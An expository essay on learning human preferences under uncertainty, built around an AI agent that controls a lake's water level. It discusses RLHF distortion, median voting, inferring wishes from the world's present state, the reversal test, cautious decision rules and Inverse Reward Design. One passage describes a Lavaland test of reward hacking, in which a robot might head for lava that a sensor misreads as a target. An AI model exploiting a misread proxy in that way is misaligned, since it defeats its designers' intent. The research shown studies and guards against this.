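
Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a method can lose when it has only comparisons. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and each person makes one noisy comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

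(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so for some populations no method can achieve more than about 40% of the possible average. The standard method, which fits one reward model and maximises it, has a distortion of at least about β when β is large. It can do far worse if the trained model must also stay close to the original one. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for an option, or a random mixture of options, that no other option beats in pairwise votes. This keeps the distortion at about β/2 with or without that constraint.

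Other researchers learn a separate reward function for each person instead of combining everyone's preferences. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) did this for groups of users with different preferences in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that training with their method requires knowing who made each comparison. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of that person's comparisons. Personalisation suits a chatbot, which can answer each user differently, but the valley has only one lake, so the agent must still choose one level for everyone.

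### The median level

Suppose the lake is now 50 metres deep and five residents have favourite depths of 10, 44, 52, 54 and 55 metres. Each likes a depth less the further it is from their favourite. The median, or middle value, is 52 metres, so an agent that follows it raises the level by 2 metres. The mean is 43 metres, so an agent that follows the mean lowers the level by 7 metres.

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked, the median favourite beats every other level in a pairwise vote. Here, the residents who want 52, 54 and 55 metres would vote for 52 over any lower level, and those who want 10, 44 and 52 would vote for it over any higher one. Nash learning would therefore also choose 52 metres if the residents always voted for the level they preferred.

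Which rule does more good depends on how quickly people's losses grow:

| Depth | Total loss if each resident loses 1 per metre from their favourite | Total loss if each loses the square of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 43 m (mean) | 66 | 1,436 |
| 50 m (today) | 57 | 1,681 |
| 52 m (median) | 55 | 1,841 |

The median always minimises the total in the middle column, and the mean always minimises the total in the right column. With squared losses, following the median is worse than leaving the lake alone, because of the resident who wants it nearly empty.

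An advantage of the median is that nobody gains by lying about their favourite level. Under the mean, the resident who wants 44 metres could claim to want 49, which would move the result from 43 to exactly 44. Under the median, the result is 52, and she can't bring it closer to 44 because any answer up to 52 leaves it there and a higher answer can only raise it.

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that there is a family of such rules, which take the median after adding some fixed votes to the real ones. For example, the agent could add four votes for today's level of 50 metres to the five residents' votes. The lake would then stay at 50 metres unless all five residents wanted it higher or all five wanted it lower, in which case it would move to whichever of their preferred levels was closest to 50. Residents would still have no reason to lie, but any one of them could block a change.

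### What the median leaves out

The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If the resident who wants 10 metres lost 20 points for every metre above that, and each of the others lost 1 point for every metre away from their favourite, the total loss would be 853 points at 52 metres and 165 at 10 metres. The median would still be 52. An agent could give her vote more weight, but she would then have a reason to exaggerate her losses.

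The median also leaves out anyone the agent didn't ask. If two farmers downstream both wanted a depth of 20 metres, including them would move the median from 52 to 44, and the agent would lower the lake instead of raising it. Pooled training data can have a similar bias. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority votes on labels can under-represent some social groups.

If preferences aren't single-peaked, there may be no level that wins every vote. Suppose Ana likes a full lake best, then half-full, then dry. Ben likes half-full best, then dry, then full. Carl likes dry best, then full, then half-full, because he hates the mud. Full beats half-full, half-full beats dry, and dry beats full, each by two votes to one. The median favourite is half-full, but Ana and Carl would both vote to fill the lake rather than leave it there.

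The same can happen with two quantities, even if everyone has a single favourite combination. Suppose Ana now wants no change, Ben wants 3 more metres of water, and Carl wants motorboats allowed for 3 more hours a day. Each judges a plan by its straight-line distance from their favourite, counting a metre the same as an hour. The median for each quantity is no change, but Ben and Carl would both prefer a plan with one more metre and one more hour. Ana and Ben prefer one more metre alone to that plan, and Ana and Carl prefer no change to one more metre alone, so the votes return to no change. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that with several quantities there is usually no option that beats all others, and that a suitable series of majority votes can lead to almost any outcome.

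### One person who wants both

A single resident can also want opposite directions at different times. Suppose she wants the lake higher in summer for her boat and lower in winter, when it floods her cellar. If she answers a survey equally often in each season but the dates aren't recorded, her answers cancel out and she appears indifferent. Asking her twice could also mislead the agent, because she would seem firm if asked twice on the same day and wavering if asked six months apart. If the agent takes the date into account, it can raise the lake in spring and lower it in autumn. It couldn't satisfy two residents with permanently opposite wishes that way.

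Some answers don't reflect a settled wish. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people's answers range from stable preferences to responses with no underlying preference, and that researchers lack tools to tell where a given answer falls. A resident may also be unable to choose because she cares about both her boat and her neighbour's cellar and can't trade one against the other. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley observes that systems that let people express doubt treat it as either uninformative or a sign that the options are about equally good. He suggests letting the agent's objective leave some pairs of options unranked, but acknowledges that it is then hard to say how the agent should act.

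## Does the present state of the world show what people want?

Besides votes and surveys, an agent could use the present state of the world as evidence of what people want. If people have lived beside the lake for a century and could have changed its level, they have probably brought it close to one that suits them, so the agent could learn something about their wishes by measuring the lake's current depth.

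### The argument and its premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. People care about the quantity.
2. They could change it for less than the change would be worth to them.
3. They could tell, at least roughly, which levels suited them.
4. They have had time to act.
5. They are the people the agent should serve, and their wishes and circumstances haven't changed much since.

If all five hold, today's level is close to one that people like, and a large change either way would probably make them worse off.

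Residents who gained from every extra metre would have filled the lake to 60 metres, and those who lost from every extra metre would have emptied it. A lake at 50 metres is therefore evidence against both of the agent's original hypotheses about the sign of θ and in favour of a single-peaked preference with its peak near 50. An agent that believed in such a peak, with k = 0.05 as before, would lower the lake by 1 metre instead of draining it.

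The second premise matters a great deal. Suppose the residents lose 2 for every metre they move the water. They would leave the lake alone whether θ was +1 or −1, because they would lose 2 to gain 1. An untouched lake then shows only that θ lies between −2 and +2, which the agent already believed.

In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) uses the argument to explain how a robot can be useful when it knows little about people's wishes. Someone who asks for coffee reveals that she values it more than the robot expected. The robot doesn't need to know what she thinks about everything else in the house, as long as it leaves those things unchanged. Russell says leaving them unchanged is usually good because the world is roughly in the "stationary distribution" produced by agents acting on their preferences. A stationary distribution is the pattern of states that a random process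 settles into over a long time. If the residents push the lake back towards 50 metres whenever rain or drought moves it, a stranger who visits on a random day will probably see a level they like.

Russell's later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates a principle from his book *Human Compatible*, that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. He expects a machine that doesn't know the value of something to avoid changing it, and calls this "minimally invasive" behaviour. But the example of the straight-line agent showed that uncertainty alone doesn't produce this behaviour. The machine also has to believe that today's level is probably a good one.

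The argument may be stronger for levels nobody has seen. People's surroundings suit them far better than a random arrangement of matter would, so a state unlike anything in their experience is more likely to be terrible than wonderful. Asking them may not help much, because people are poor judges of conditions they have never lived in. If they had been able to foresee that such a state would be good and to bring it about, they would probably have done so already.

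Suppose the lake has always been between 47 and 53 metres deep. The agent still gives θ = +1 and θ = −1 even odds, but it adds a 10% chance that any level outside that range would be a disaster with a value of −100. The expected value of draining the lake is then 5 − 10 = −5, so the agent stops at 47 metres, for an expected gain of 0.3. The weak point is the claim that people would already have made any change they wanted. They could not have made changes that have only just become possible, and a capable new machine makes many changes possible for the first time.

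### Adding up the possible pasts

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned the argument into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. (Shah also made the idea the subject of his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*.) A robot arrives in a place where a person, Alice, has been acting for T steps. It sees only the present state, s₀, and asks how probable that state would be if Alice had wanted one thing or another:

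p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ),

where the sum covers every past that ends in s₀. A past consists of a starting state and everything Alice did and caused from then on. Its probability is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at each step by the chance that Alice would choose that action and the chance that the action would have that result. The chance that Alice would choose an action comes from the noisily rational model.

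Suppose the lake leaks a metre a year unless the residents pay 0.5 to top it up. The agent knows that the lake was 50 metres deep three years ago and sees that it is 50 metres deep now, so the residents must have paid every year. If we count only the payment and the gain or loss from that year's metre, paying is worth +0.5 to them if θ = +1 and −1.5 if θ = −1. With β = 1, they would pay with probability 0.622 in the first case and 0.182 in the second. The probability of paying three times is then 0.241 in the first case and 0.006 in the second, so the agent becomes 98% sure that θ = +1.

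Now suppose the lake is equally likely to have started at 50 or 51 metres. If it started at 51, the residents paid in two of the three years and skipped the other, which gives three possible pasts. Adding these to the past that started at 50 gives the observed level a probability of 0.340 if θ = +1 and 0.044 if θ = −1. The agent is now only 89% sure that θ = +1, because the residents may have skipped a year.

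In a larger world there are too many pasts to list. The algorithm starts with a guess at θ and adjusts it in small steps to make s₀ more probable. Each step is an average of the adjustments that inverse reinforcement learning would make from each possible past, weighted by the probability of that past given s₀ and the current guess. The algorithm can calculate this average without listing the pasts by moving forward one time step at a time and keeping running totals for each state.

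The learned reward usually rates the present state as the best one, so a robot that maximised it alone would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the learned reward to the reward for the robot's task, with a number λ that sets the balance between the two.

### What the robot learned in each test

The researchers tested the method in small grid worlds where the robot's instructions left out something Alice cared about. They compared a robot using the method with one that only followed the instructions and two that were penalized for side effects.

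| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for any change from the starting state | Penalty for making states harder to reach | Shah and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, with the train in the instructions | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
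| Batteries, without the train in the instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the vase test, the robot has to reach a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Alice could easily have broken the vase when she crossed the room earlier, but it is intact, so the robot infers that she dislikes broken vases and goes around the vase. It also infers that she likes carpets a little, because her likely routes crossed them.

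The second test adds a toy train that breaks if the robot steps on it. The method gives a negative weight to a broken train and no weight to the train's position, since a preference about its position would not help explain what the robot sees. The robot penalized for any change immediately breaks the train, because that keeps the train in the same place.

In the apple test, the robot has no instructions. The basket was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples, so the robot concludes that she wants apples there and picks more.

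In the battery test, the train stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a new battery. Alice started with two spare batteries and one is left. The robot correctly infers that she wants the train to run, but it also infers that she wants fewer batteries, because the two wishes explain the missing battery almost equally well. This mistake does no harm in the test, since the robot has to use up a battery anyway, but a similar one could do harm at the lake. If the residents had lowered the lake by 5 metres to water their fields, an agent might conclude that they wanted it lower and keep draining it after the fields had enough water.

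The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had no reason to go near it, so the intact vase was not evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because she would have passed it from some of the possible starting points.

The robot also needs to know how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates her interest in apples, since someone who wanted apples much would have picked more than two in 100 steps. Similarly, an agent that thought the residents had controlled the dam for a century, when they only got the key last week, would take an unchanged lake as much stronger evidence than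 it is.

Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic. They gave the robot a list of the features that might matter and a complete model of how the world works. They also assumed that Alice was competent, which rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, that she wanted the vase broken and reliably acted against that wish.

### From grids to moving bodies

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) samples likely pasts instead. It trains one neural network to infer what the person has just done and another to infer what the world looked like before that. Running both repeatedly takes the simulation back in time. The program then simulates forward from that earlier state, with a simulated person who acts on its current estimate of what the real person wants. Suppose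 the estimate is wrong and says that she wants a vase broken. The backward runs contain an intact vase, because the real one is intact, but in the forward runs the simulated person breaks it. The program reduces the mismatch by lowering its reward for broken vases.

In one test, the researchers trained one simulated animal to run forwards and another to run backwards by reversing the sign of the reward. They then gave the program a single snapshot of each. From the snapshot of the forward runner, it learned to run forwards with an average score of 4,591, compared with 13,236 for an animal trained on the true reward. From the snapshot of the backward runner, it learned to run backwards and scored 5,730, compared with 13,361.

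A much simpler program, which just rewarded any resemblance to the snapshot, did better on both, with 6,466 and 12,443. The snapshots included the speed of every joint as well as its position, so the direction of travel was probably easy to infer. The simpler program scored only 6 out of 1,000 at balancing a pole, against 303 for the full method, and it couldn't learn to balance the animal on one leg.

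The depth of a lake at one moment doesn't show whether people are trying to raise or lower it. Seeing pumps running, and which way the water is going, gives much better evidence of what people want. Lindner and colleagues make the general point that anything the user "put effort into in the past" is probably something the agent should do too. They add that the absence of effort can mislead. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, so a robot can't infer from the mess how clean he would like it to be.

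### Three histories of the same lake

The lake could be 50 metres deep for different reasons. For example, it might leak, and the residents might pay every year to top it up. By the earlier calculation, three such payments are enough to make the agent 98% sure that the residents want more water than they would get by doing nothing.

The residents might still prefer a level above 50 metres. If they could have bought a 51st metre for 0.5 and didn't, it is worth less than 0.5 to them, but they might be glad to have it for free. Suppose their yearly loss is 0.05 times the square of the distance from their favourite level. They stop buying at 50 metres because one more metre would be worth just 0.5, so their favourite level is 55. The agent can hold back water for only 0.1 per metre, so it should raise the lake by 4 metres, for a net gain of 0.8 a year. People working against a natural drift tend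 to stop before they reach their favourite level, so their effort shows which way they would go if going further were cheaper. If the lake naturally rose and the residents paid to pump it out, the same reasoning would favour a level below 50 metres.

If instead nobody had ever been able to change the lake's depth, a depth of 50 metres would be equally probable whether θ is +1 or −1. The odds would stay even, and the straight-line agent would drain the lake.

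That might well be a mistake, because people adapt to what they can't control. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent using their method wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because people didn't put it there, even though they need it. People evolved to suit the air, and the residents may similarly have built their jetties and wells to suit the lake. An agent can learn from where they built the jetties, because they chose the location.

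In a third history, a former owner set the level for his own profit, perhaps because his turbines ran best at 50 metres. The depth is then evidence of what suited the turbines. If he paid for the three top-ups but an agent thought the residents had, the agent would be 98% sure that the residents wanted more water, even if their cellars had been flooded the whole time.

An agent that knows it might be wrong about who paid is less confident that θ = +1. Suppose it thinks the owner and the residents are equally likely to have paid, and that the owner would have paid each year with probability 0.9, whatever the residents wanted. After three payments, it is only 57% sure that θ = +1, which is still just enough for the straight-line agent to fill the lake. Most real places have a mixture of such histories. Lindner and colleagues note that their method assumes one person shaped the world, whereas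 usually many people act at once and limit what the others can do.

### The reversal test

People may also leave a level alone because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had very reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the second group's. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the first group's. If the lake's residents are like these customers, most would vote for 50 metres now and would have voted for 45 if the lake had always been 45 metres deep.

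Bostrom and Ord call an irrational preference for things as they are "status quo bias", and they propose a way to detect it. If somebody thinks that raising a quantity would be bad and that lowering it would be bad too, they should explain why the present level can't be improved. Without an explanation, we should suspect bias, because only a few of a quantity's possible values are likely to be better than the values on either side, and it would be a coincidence if today's value were one of them. Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe way to make people more intelligent. Most of those who object to it would also object to making people less intelligent, so they have to explain why today's level should be best.

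This argument and the argument from a world that people have shaped mostly concern changes of different sizes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the level is nearly right, with the residents' favourite 2 metres above or below today's, and k = 0.05. Leaving revenue aside, a change of 10 metres costs them 3 in the right direction and 7 in the wrong one. A change of 1 metre gains them 0.15 in the right direction and costs them 0.25 in the wrong one. So a large change is bad either way, as the argument from a shaped world implies, while a small change in one direction would be an improvement, as Bostrom and Ord would expect. They acknowledge that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best level.

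Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), discussing household chores in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, point out that we want our houses to be different from the way they are, but that most of the ways they could be different are undesirable. That is clearly true of a house full of objects, but a lake's water level can only rise or fall, so the agent can't assume that a small change in it is bad just because most rearrangements of the world are.

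### Reasons that pass the test

Bostrom and Ord consider several reasons why a quantity's current level might be best. One is that evolution could have tuned it, as it presumably tuned the size of the heart relative to the body. They accept this explanation only if the quantity plays the same role today as it did for our ancestors, the trade-offs haven't changed, evolution had time to find the best value, and the value that was best for having offspring is also best for our well-being. They think human intelligence fails these conditions. For example, a large brain uses a lot of energy, which mattered more when food was scarce than it does now that food is easy to get.

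The residents' control of the lake could serve the same role as evolution, under similar conditions. Boats and wells would have to matter as much as they used to, and moving water would have to cost about the same as before. The residents would need to have tried enough water levels to find a good one. Whoever controlled the dam would also need to have wanted what the residents want, and the former owner did not.

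A better level can also be expensive to reach. Bostrom and Ord give the example of switching the United States to metric units. They warn that people easily exaggerate such costs, which occur once, while the benefits last. If moving the jetties costs 20 and the residents gain 3 a year from a higher lake, their total gain exceeds the cost in the seventh year.

Risk is another possible reason to leave things alone, but only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty by itself doesn't favour the present level, since the results could also be better than anyone expected. (They also discuss the view that we should benefit only people who will exist whatever we do, which bears on changing people more than on changing lakes.)

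Many philosophers have since used the test to accuse defenders of the status quo of bias. Critics reply that it is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognised. The test is weakest where people have a record of adjusting the quantity for their own benefit, as the residents do in the first history, and stronger in the other two histories, where nobody has tried to find the level that suits them.

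### Reversing twice

Transition costs are hard to estimate, so Bostrom and Ord add a second test that takes them into account. In this test, a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a safe, permanent treatment would exactly cancel its effect. Most people would want the treatment. Years later, the poison starts to disappear, and because the treatment is permanent, everyone will become more intelligent than they were at the beginning. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. If people would accept the higher level of intelligence in that case, with all the upheaval it brings, it is hard to see why they should refuse the treatment today.

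At the lake, the natural change could be a drier climate that is about to lower the water by 3 metres. Suppose the residents would build a weir to keep it at 50 metres. Decades later the rain returns, and with the weir in place the lake will rise to 53 metres. If the residents would let it rise, there is a good case for building the weir now. If they would take the weir down, they have a real preference for 50 metres. The comparison works only if taking the weir down is cheap, since otherwise they might accept 53 metres to avoid the expense.

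The present level sometimes passes this test. Bostrom and Ord imagine making everyone four inches taller, which would bring no obvious benefit and leave people with clothes, buildings and vehicles of the wrong size. If something were about to make everyone shorter, we might use growth hormone to prevent it, then stop once the cause had gone. A lake's present depth could also be worth keeping, even if nobody chose it, if the residents have built everything on the shore for a depth of 50 metres.

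## What should an agent do while the direction is unknown?

Suppose the agent has learned nothing useful from votes, surveys or the lake's history, and still gives θ = +1 and θ = −1 even odds. It has to set the water level anyway. If it maximises expected utility, only the mean weight matters, so it drains the lake. Decision theorists have proposed several more cautious rules, but these lead to very different decisions about the water.

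### Four rules, five answers

If the agent changes the level by x metres, the total is 0.9x if θ = +1 and −1.1x if θ = −1. The average of the two is −0.1x, which is highest at x = −50, so an agent that maximizes expected utility would choose x = −50.

A risk-averse agent passes each total y through a curve before averaging. A common choice is −e^(−ay), which makes each further unit of loss hurt more than the last and each further unit of gain help less. The number a sets how averse the agent is to risk. With a = 1, it maximises

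−½e^(−0.9x) − ½e^(1.1x).

The slope is zero where 0.9e^(−0.9x) = 1.1e^(1.1x), which gives x = ½ ln(0.9/1.1), or about −0.1. The agent therefore lowers the lake by about 10 centimetres.

Under the worst-case rule, the agent makes the lower of the two totals as high as possible. Raising the lake loses 1.1 per metre if θ = −1, and lowering it loses 0.9 per metre if θ = +1. Leaving it alone loses nothing, so the agent chooses x = 0.

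That calculation measures the residents' gains and losses from today's water level. We could just as well measure from the lake bed, so that the residents' welfare is θ times the depth, or θ(50 + x). The totals then become 0.9x + 50 and −1.1x − 50. The second total is lower at every depth above zero, and it rises as the water falls, so the worst-case agent drains the lake. This guarantees a total of +5 when welfare is measured from the bed.

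Minimax regret keeps the largest possible regret, or shortfall from the best result, as small as it can be. The best total is 9 if θ = +1 and 55 if θ = −1, so the regrets are 9 − 0.9x and 55 + 1.1x. One falls as the other rises, so the larger of them is smallest where they are equal, at x = −23. (Counting only the residents' welfare, the answer was −20. Revenue accounts for the other 3 metres.)

| Rule | What the agent does | Total if θ = +1 | Total if θ = −1 |
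|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Lowers it 50 m | −45 | +55 |
| Risk-averse, a = 1 | Lowers it 0.1 m | −0.09 | +0.11 |
| Worst case, counted from today's level | Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case, counted from the bed | Lowers it 50 m | −45 | +55 |
| Minimax regret | Lowers it 23 m | −20.7 | +25.3 |

The totals in the table all count from today's level, to make them comparable.

### What the answers depend on

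The reference point is the level at which both hypotheses give the same value. If it lies r metres from today's level, the worst-case total is −|x − r| − 0.1x, which is highest at x = r. So a worst-case agent moves the water to whatever level its designer happened to measure from. If the designer had measured from a full lake, the agent would fill the lake. The risk-averse agent stops 10 centimetres below the reference point, wherever that is.

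Counting from today's level assumes that 50 metres is exactly as good for people who want more water as for people who want less. "People want more water" doesn't imply this, because it only ranks the possible levels against each other. Counting from today builds in a preference for leaving things alone, which is reasonable if the residents have adjusted the lake to suit themselves and arbitrary if they never could.

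Changing the reference point doesn't change which option is best under expected utility or minimax regret. Under each hypothesis, it adds the same constant to every option's utility, so the options keep their ranking by average utility and their distances from the best option.

The risk-averse rule also depends on the size of the unit. If the designer switches from dollars to cents and leaves *a* at 1, every total becomes 100 times larger and the agent lowers the lake by 1 millimetre. If she switches to thousands of dollars, it drains the lake. She can correct for this by changing *a* along with the unit, but then she has to know how large a loss must be to worry about, and she can't work that out from *a*.

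Minimax regret depends on options that the agent doesn't use. If engineers made the dam 10 metres taller, so that the lake could rise by 20 metres, the regrets would become 18 − 0.9x and 55 + 1.1x, and the agent would lower the lake by 18.5 metres instead of 23. Its choice would change even though it wouldn't fill the new space and nobody had learned anything about the residents.

Neither minimax regret nor the worst-case rule uses the probabilities. If the agent became 99% sure that θ = +1, minimax regret would still have it lower the lake by 23 metres, for an expected loss of about 20, even though filling the lake would bring an expected gain of about 9. Under the worst-case rule it would still do nothing, because a single far-fetched hypothesis is enough to stop it from acting.

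*Maximising a quantile* is a compromise. *Quantile Maximization* describes agents that judge an action by a chosen point in the distribution of its possible results, such as the result with only a 5% chance of anything worse. The worst-case rule is the extreme version, which uses the lowest point. In the earlier example, with a 90% chance of θ = +1 and a 10% chance of θ = −20, an agent that uses the 20% point ignores the unlikely disaster and fills the lake, while one that uses the 5% point leaves the lake alone. At even odds, every point below 50% gives the same answer as the worst case, so this compromise doesn't help.

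### Do the utilities already include caution?

An economist might object that the risk-averse rule adds caution that the utilities already include. Poole and Mackworth define a person's utilities by the gambles she would accept, a definition that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If draining the lake has a utility of either −45 or +55 for her, and leaving it alone has a utility of 0, she prefers a coin toss between −45 and +55 to leaving the lake alone. If she would refuse the toss, the utilities are wrong, and the designer should correct them, perhaps by changing −45 to −60. Applying a risk-averse curve to utilities that are already correct makes the agent more cautious than the person it serves.

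This is a good objection if y is a utility in that sense. In the lake example, y is just revenue plus welfare, on a scale that keeps the arithmetic easy. The curve −e^(−y) could then be the utility function, but *a* would be a fact about people that someone has to measure, and a designer couldn't choose it to make the agent behave well.

The gamble at the lake is also unusual because no resident faces it, since the residents already know whether they want more water. The agent's coin toss is between two utility functions, and a resident's attitude to her own gambles doesn't determine how to compare a loss of 45 under one function with a gain of 55 under the other. An agent that obeys the axioms in its own choices will still maximise some average, but the axioms don't determine a common scale for the two functions.

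There is also a practical argument for maximizing expected utility. If an agent ran 10,000 dams in valleys with independent directions, draining every lake would gain 50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5,000, so an overall gain would be nearly certain. But about half the valleys would be 45 worse off, and people there could complain that the gains went to someone else. If a common cause set the direction in every valley, the risks wouldn't average out at all.

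I think the better case for caution is that the numbers are guesses. An agent that suspects its list of hypotheses is wrong has a reason to avoid situations where errors would do a lot of harm. But this doesn't settle whether a should be 1 or 0.01, and the choice makes a difference of nearly 10 metres of water.

### Reading the instructions as evidence

The agent can also use the objective its designers wrote as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat this objective as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

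In their example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on land that has only dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava. Alice's reward function has no penalty for lava because she never thought of it, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight into it.

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, judged by what she truly wants. In symbols,

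P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ).

Here w is the list of true weights, one for each feature, and φ lists how much of each feature the robot encounters in training when it follows the proxy. Their dot product w·φ is the true value of that behaviour, and β measures how reliably the designer chooses a proxy that leads to behaviour with high true value. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w, given the proxy she chose.

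Lava doesn't occur in training, so its entry in φ is zero under every proxy Alice could have written, and the true weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. Her choice of proxy is therefore equally probable whether lava is wonderful or deadly, and it doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. A robot that took her proxy literally would instead treat the missing penalty as a weight of zero.

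The same calculation applies to the lake, and it shows that an omission is informative only if the designers had a chance to see its effects. Suppose the designers could have written either "earn revenue" or "earn revenue but leave the lake alone", and they chose the first. If they tested the program on a simulator with a fixed water level, both versions would have behaved identically, so their choice is no evidence about θ. Suppose instead that the simulated lake could fall by a metre, and the revenue version lowered it. The true value of that behaviour is −0.9 if θ = +1 and +1.1 if θ = −1, while the value of the other version's behaviour is 0. With β = 1, the designers would have chosen the revenue version with probability 0.29 if θ = +1 and 0.75 if θ = −1, so the agent becomes 72% sure that people want less water.

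(In practice the robot has to compare the chosen proxy with all the others that the designer might have chosen, and each comparison means solving a planning problem. One shortcut that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use is to run the proxy in training and treat the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations by a human expert. A robot that trusts its designer more pretends to have seen more demonstrations.)

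A robot that maximises expected reward uses only the mean weight on lava, so knowing that the weight is uncertain isn't enough to keep it out of the lava. The paper therefore adds worst-case planning. The robot samples possible weight lists from its beliefs, scores each route by the sampled list that makes it look worst, and takes the route with the best score.

### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested this in Lavaland, a grid world in which the robot moves north, south, east or west. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

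In the two simpler versions, the robot could recognise every terrain. One tested for side effects, with lava missing from training. The other tested for reward hacking, where a robot scores well in a way the designer didn't intend. In that version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. A literal robot might head for the lava because it looks like a target. A robot using inverse reward design treats both sensors as equally likely to be the one Alice meant, so it goes to a target on which both agree.

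The two harder versions had no label for lava. The robot saw each square as 50 numbers, whose typical values depended on the terrain. Alice's intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, she fitted a linear formula for these rewards to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, she trained a classifier to identify the terrain and assigned rewards based on the terrain it predicted. Either way, the proxy gave lava a more or less arbitrary score.

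In the simple versions, robots using inverse reward design avoided lava much better than robots that took their rewards literally, and the linear version gave similar results. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had a fair chance of misclassifying at least one lava square as a target, and the robot had to reason about rewards after the classifier had discarded most of the information that distinguished lava from everything else.

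The unfamiliar terrain was bad in all four versions, so avoiding it would have been right every time, even if the robot's uncertainty about it had been symmetrical. The experiments therefore show that the method can detect an unknown weight, but they can't show that avoidance is the correct response when the direction is unknown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as carefully as lava. They expected the real benefit to come from using the uncertainty to choose questions for the designer, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) later tried.

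They list other limits too. The reward functions are linear, so the method can fail if no weighted sum of the available features comes close to what the designer wants. The method also assumes that her mistakes are independent, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions with cautious planning so that a robot can handle features that appear only after deployment. The robot collects the environments it meets into batches. For each environment, a person picks which of several candidate reward functions would lead to the best behaviour there, and the robot carries its updated beliefs into the next batch. Until it has learned enough, it plans for the worst case or subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Liampas reports that, on 12-by-12 grids, the robot learned faster than with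 the earlier methods and adapted quickly to new features. Worst-case planning is easier to defend as a temporary measure, because the robot misses out on the gold only until somebody tells it about gold.

### Which reference point?

The worst-case planner in Lavaland has the same weakness as the one at the lake. In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot choosing between two actions. If the designer subtracts the second action's features from both, the second action scores zero under every possible weight, and the robot will choose it unless the first is better under all of them. Subtracting the first action's features instead would favour the first. A feature's zero point is usually arbitrary, so the designer needs a principled level to compare with. The researchers compared three such levels.

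| What scores zero under every hypothesis | What an unsure robot tends to do | What the worst-case agent does at the lake |
|---|---|---|
| The initial state | Stay where it is | Leaves it at 50 m |
| The average features encountered in training | Behave as it did in training | Moves it to the level used in testing |
| A kind of average over everything it could do | Choose something that compares well with the alternatives under every hypothesis | Lowers it 22.9 m |

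For the last row, the robot takes each route's reward under each hypothesis and subtracts the logarithm of the sum of e^(reward) over all possible routes. With the sum taken as an integral over lake levels from −50 to +10, this logarithm is 9.1 if θ = +1 and 54.9 if θ = −1, so the scores become 0.9x − 9.1 and −1.1x − 54.9. These cross at x = −22.9, almost the same place as minimax regret. The two are close because the best options dominate the sum, and subtracting exactly the best result (9 and 55) would give minimax regret.

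In Lavaland, comparing with the training features worked best. The researchers think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route much like the ones it already knew. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. At the lake, if the designers tested the dam at 47 metres because they had asked the residents, moving the water to 47 metres makes sense. If 47 was just the simulator's default, the agent would lower a real lake by 3 metres to match a number nobody had thought about.

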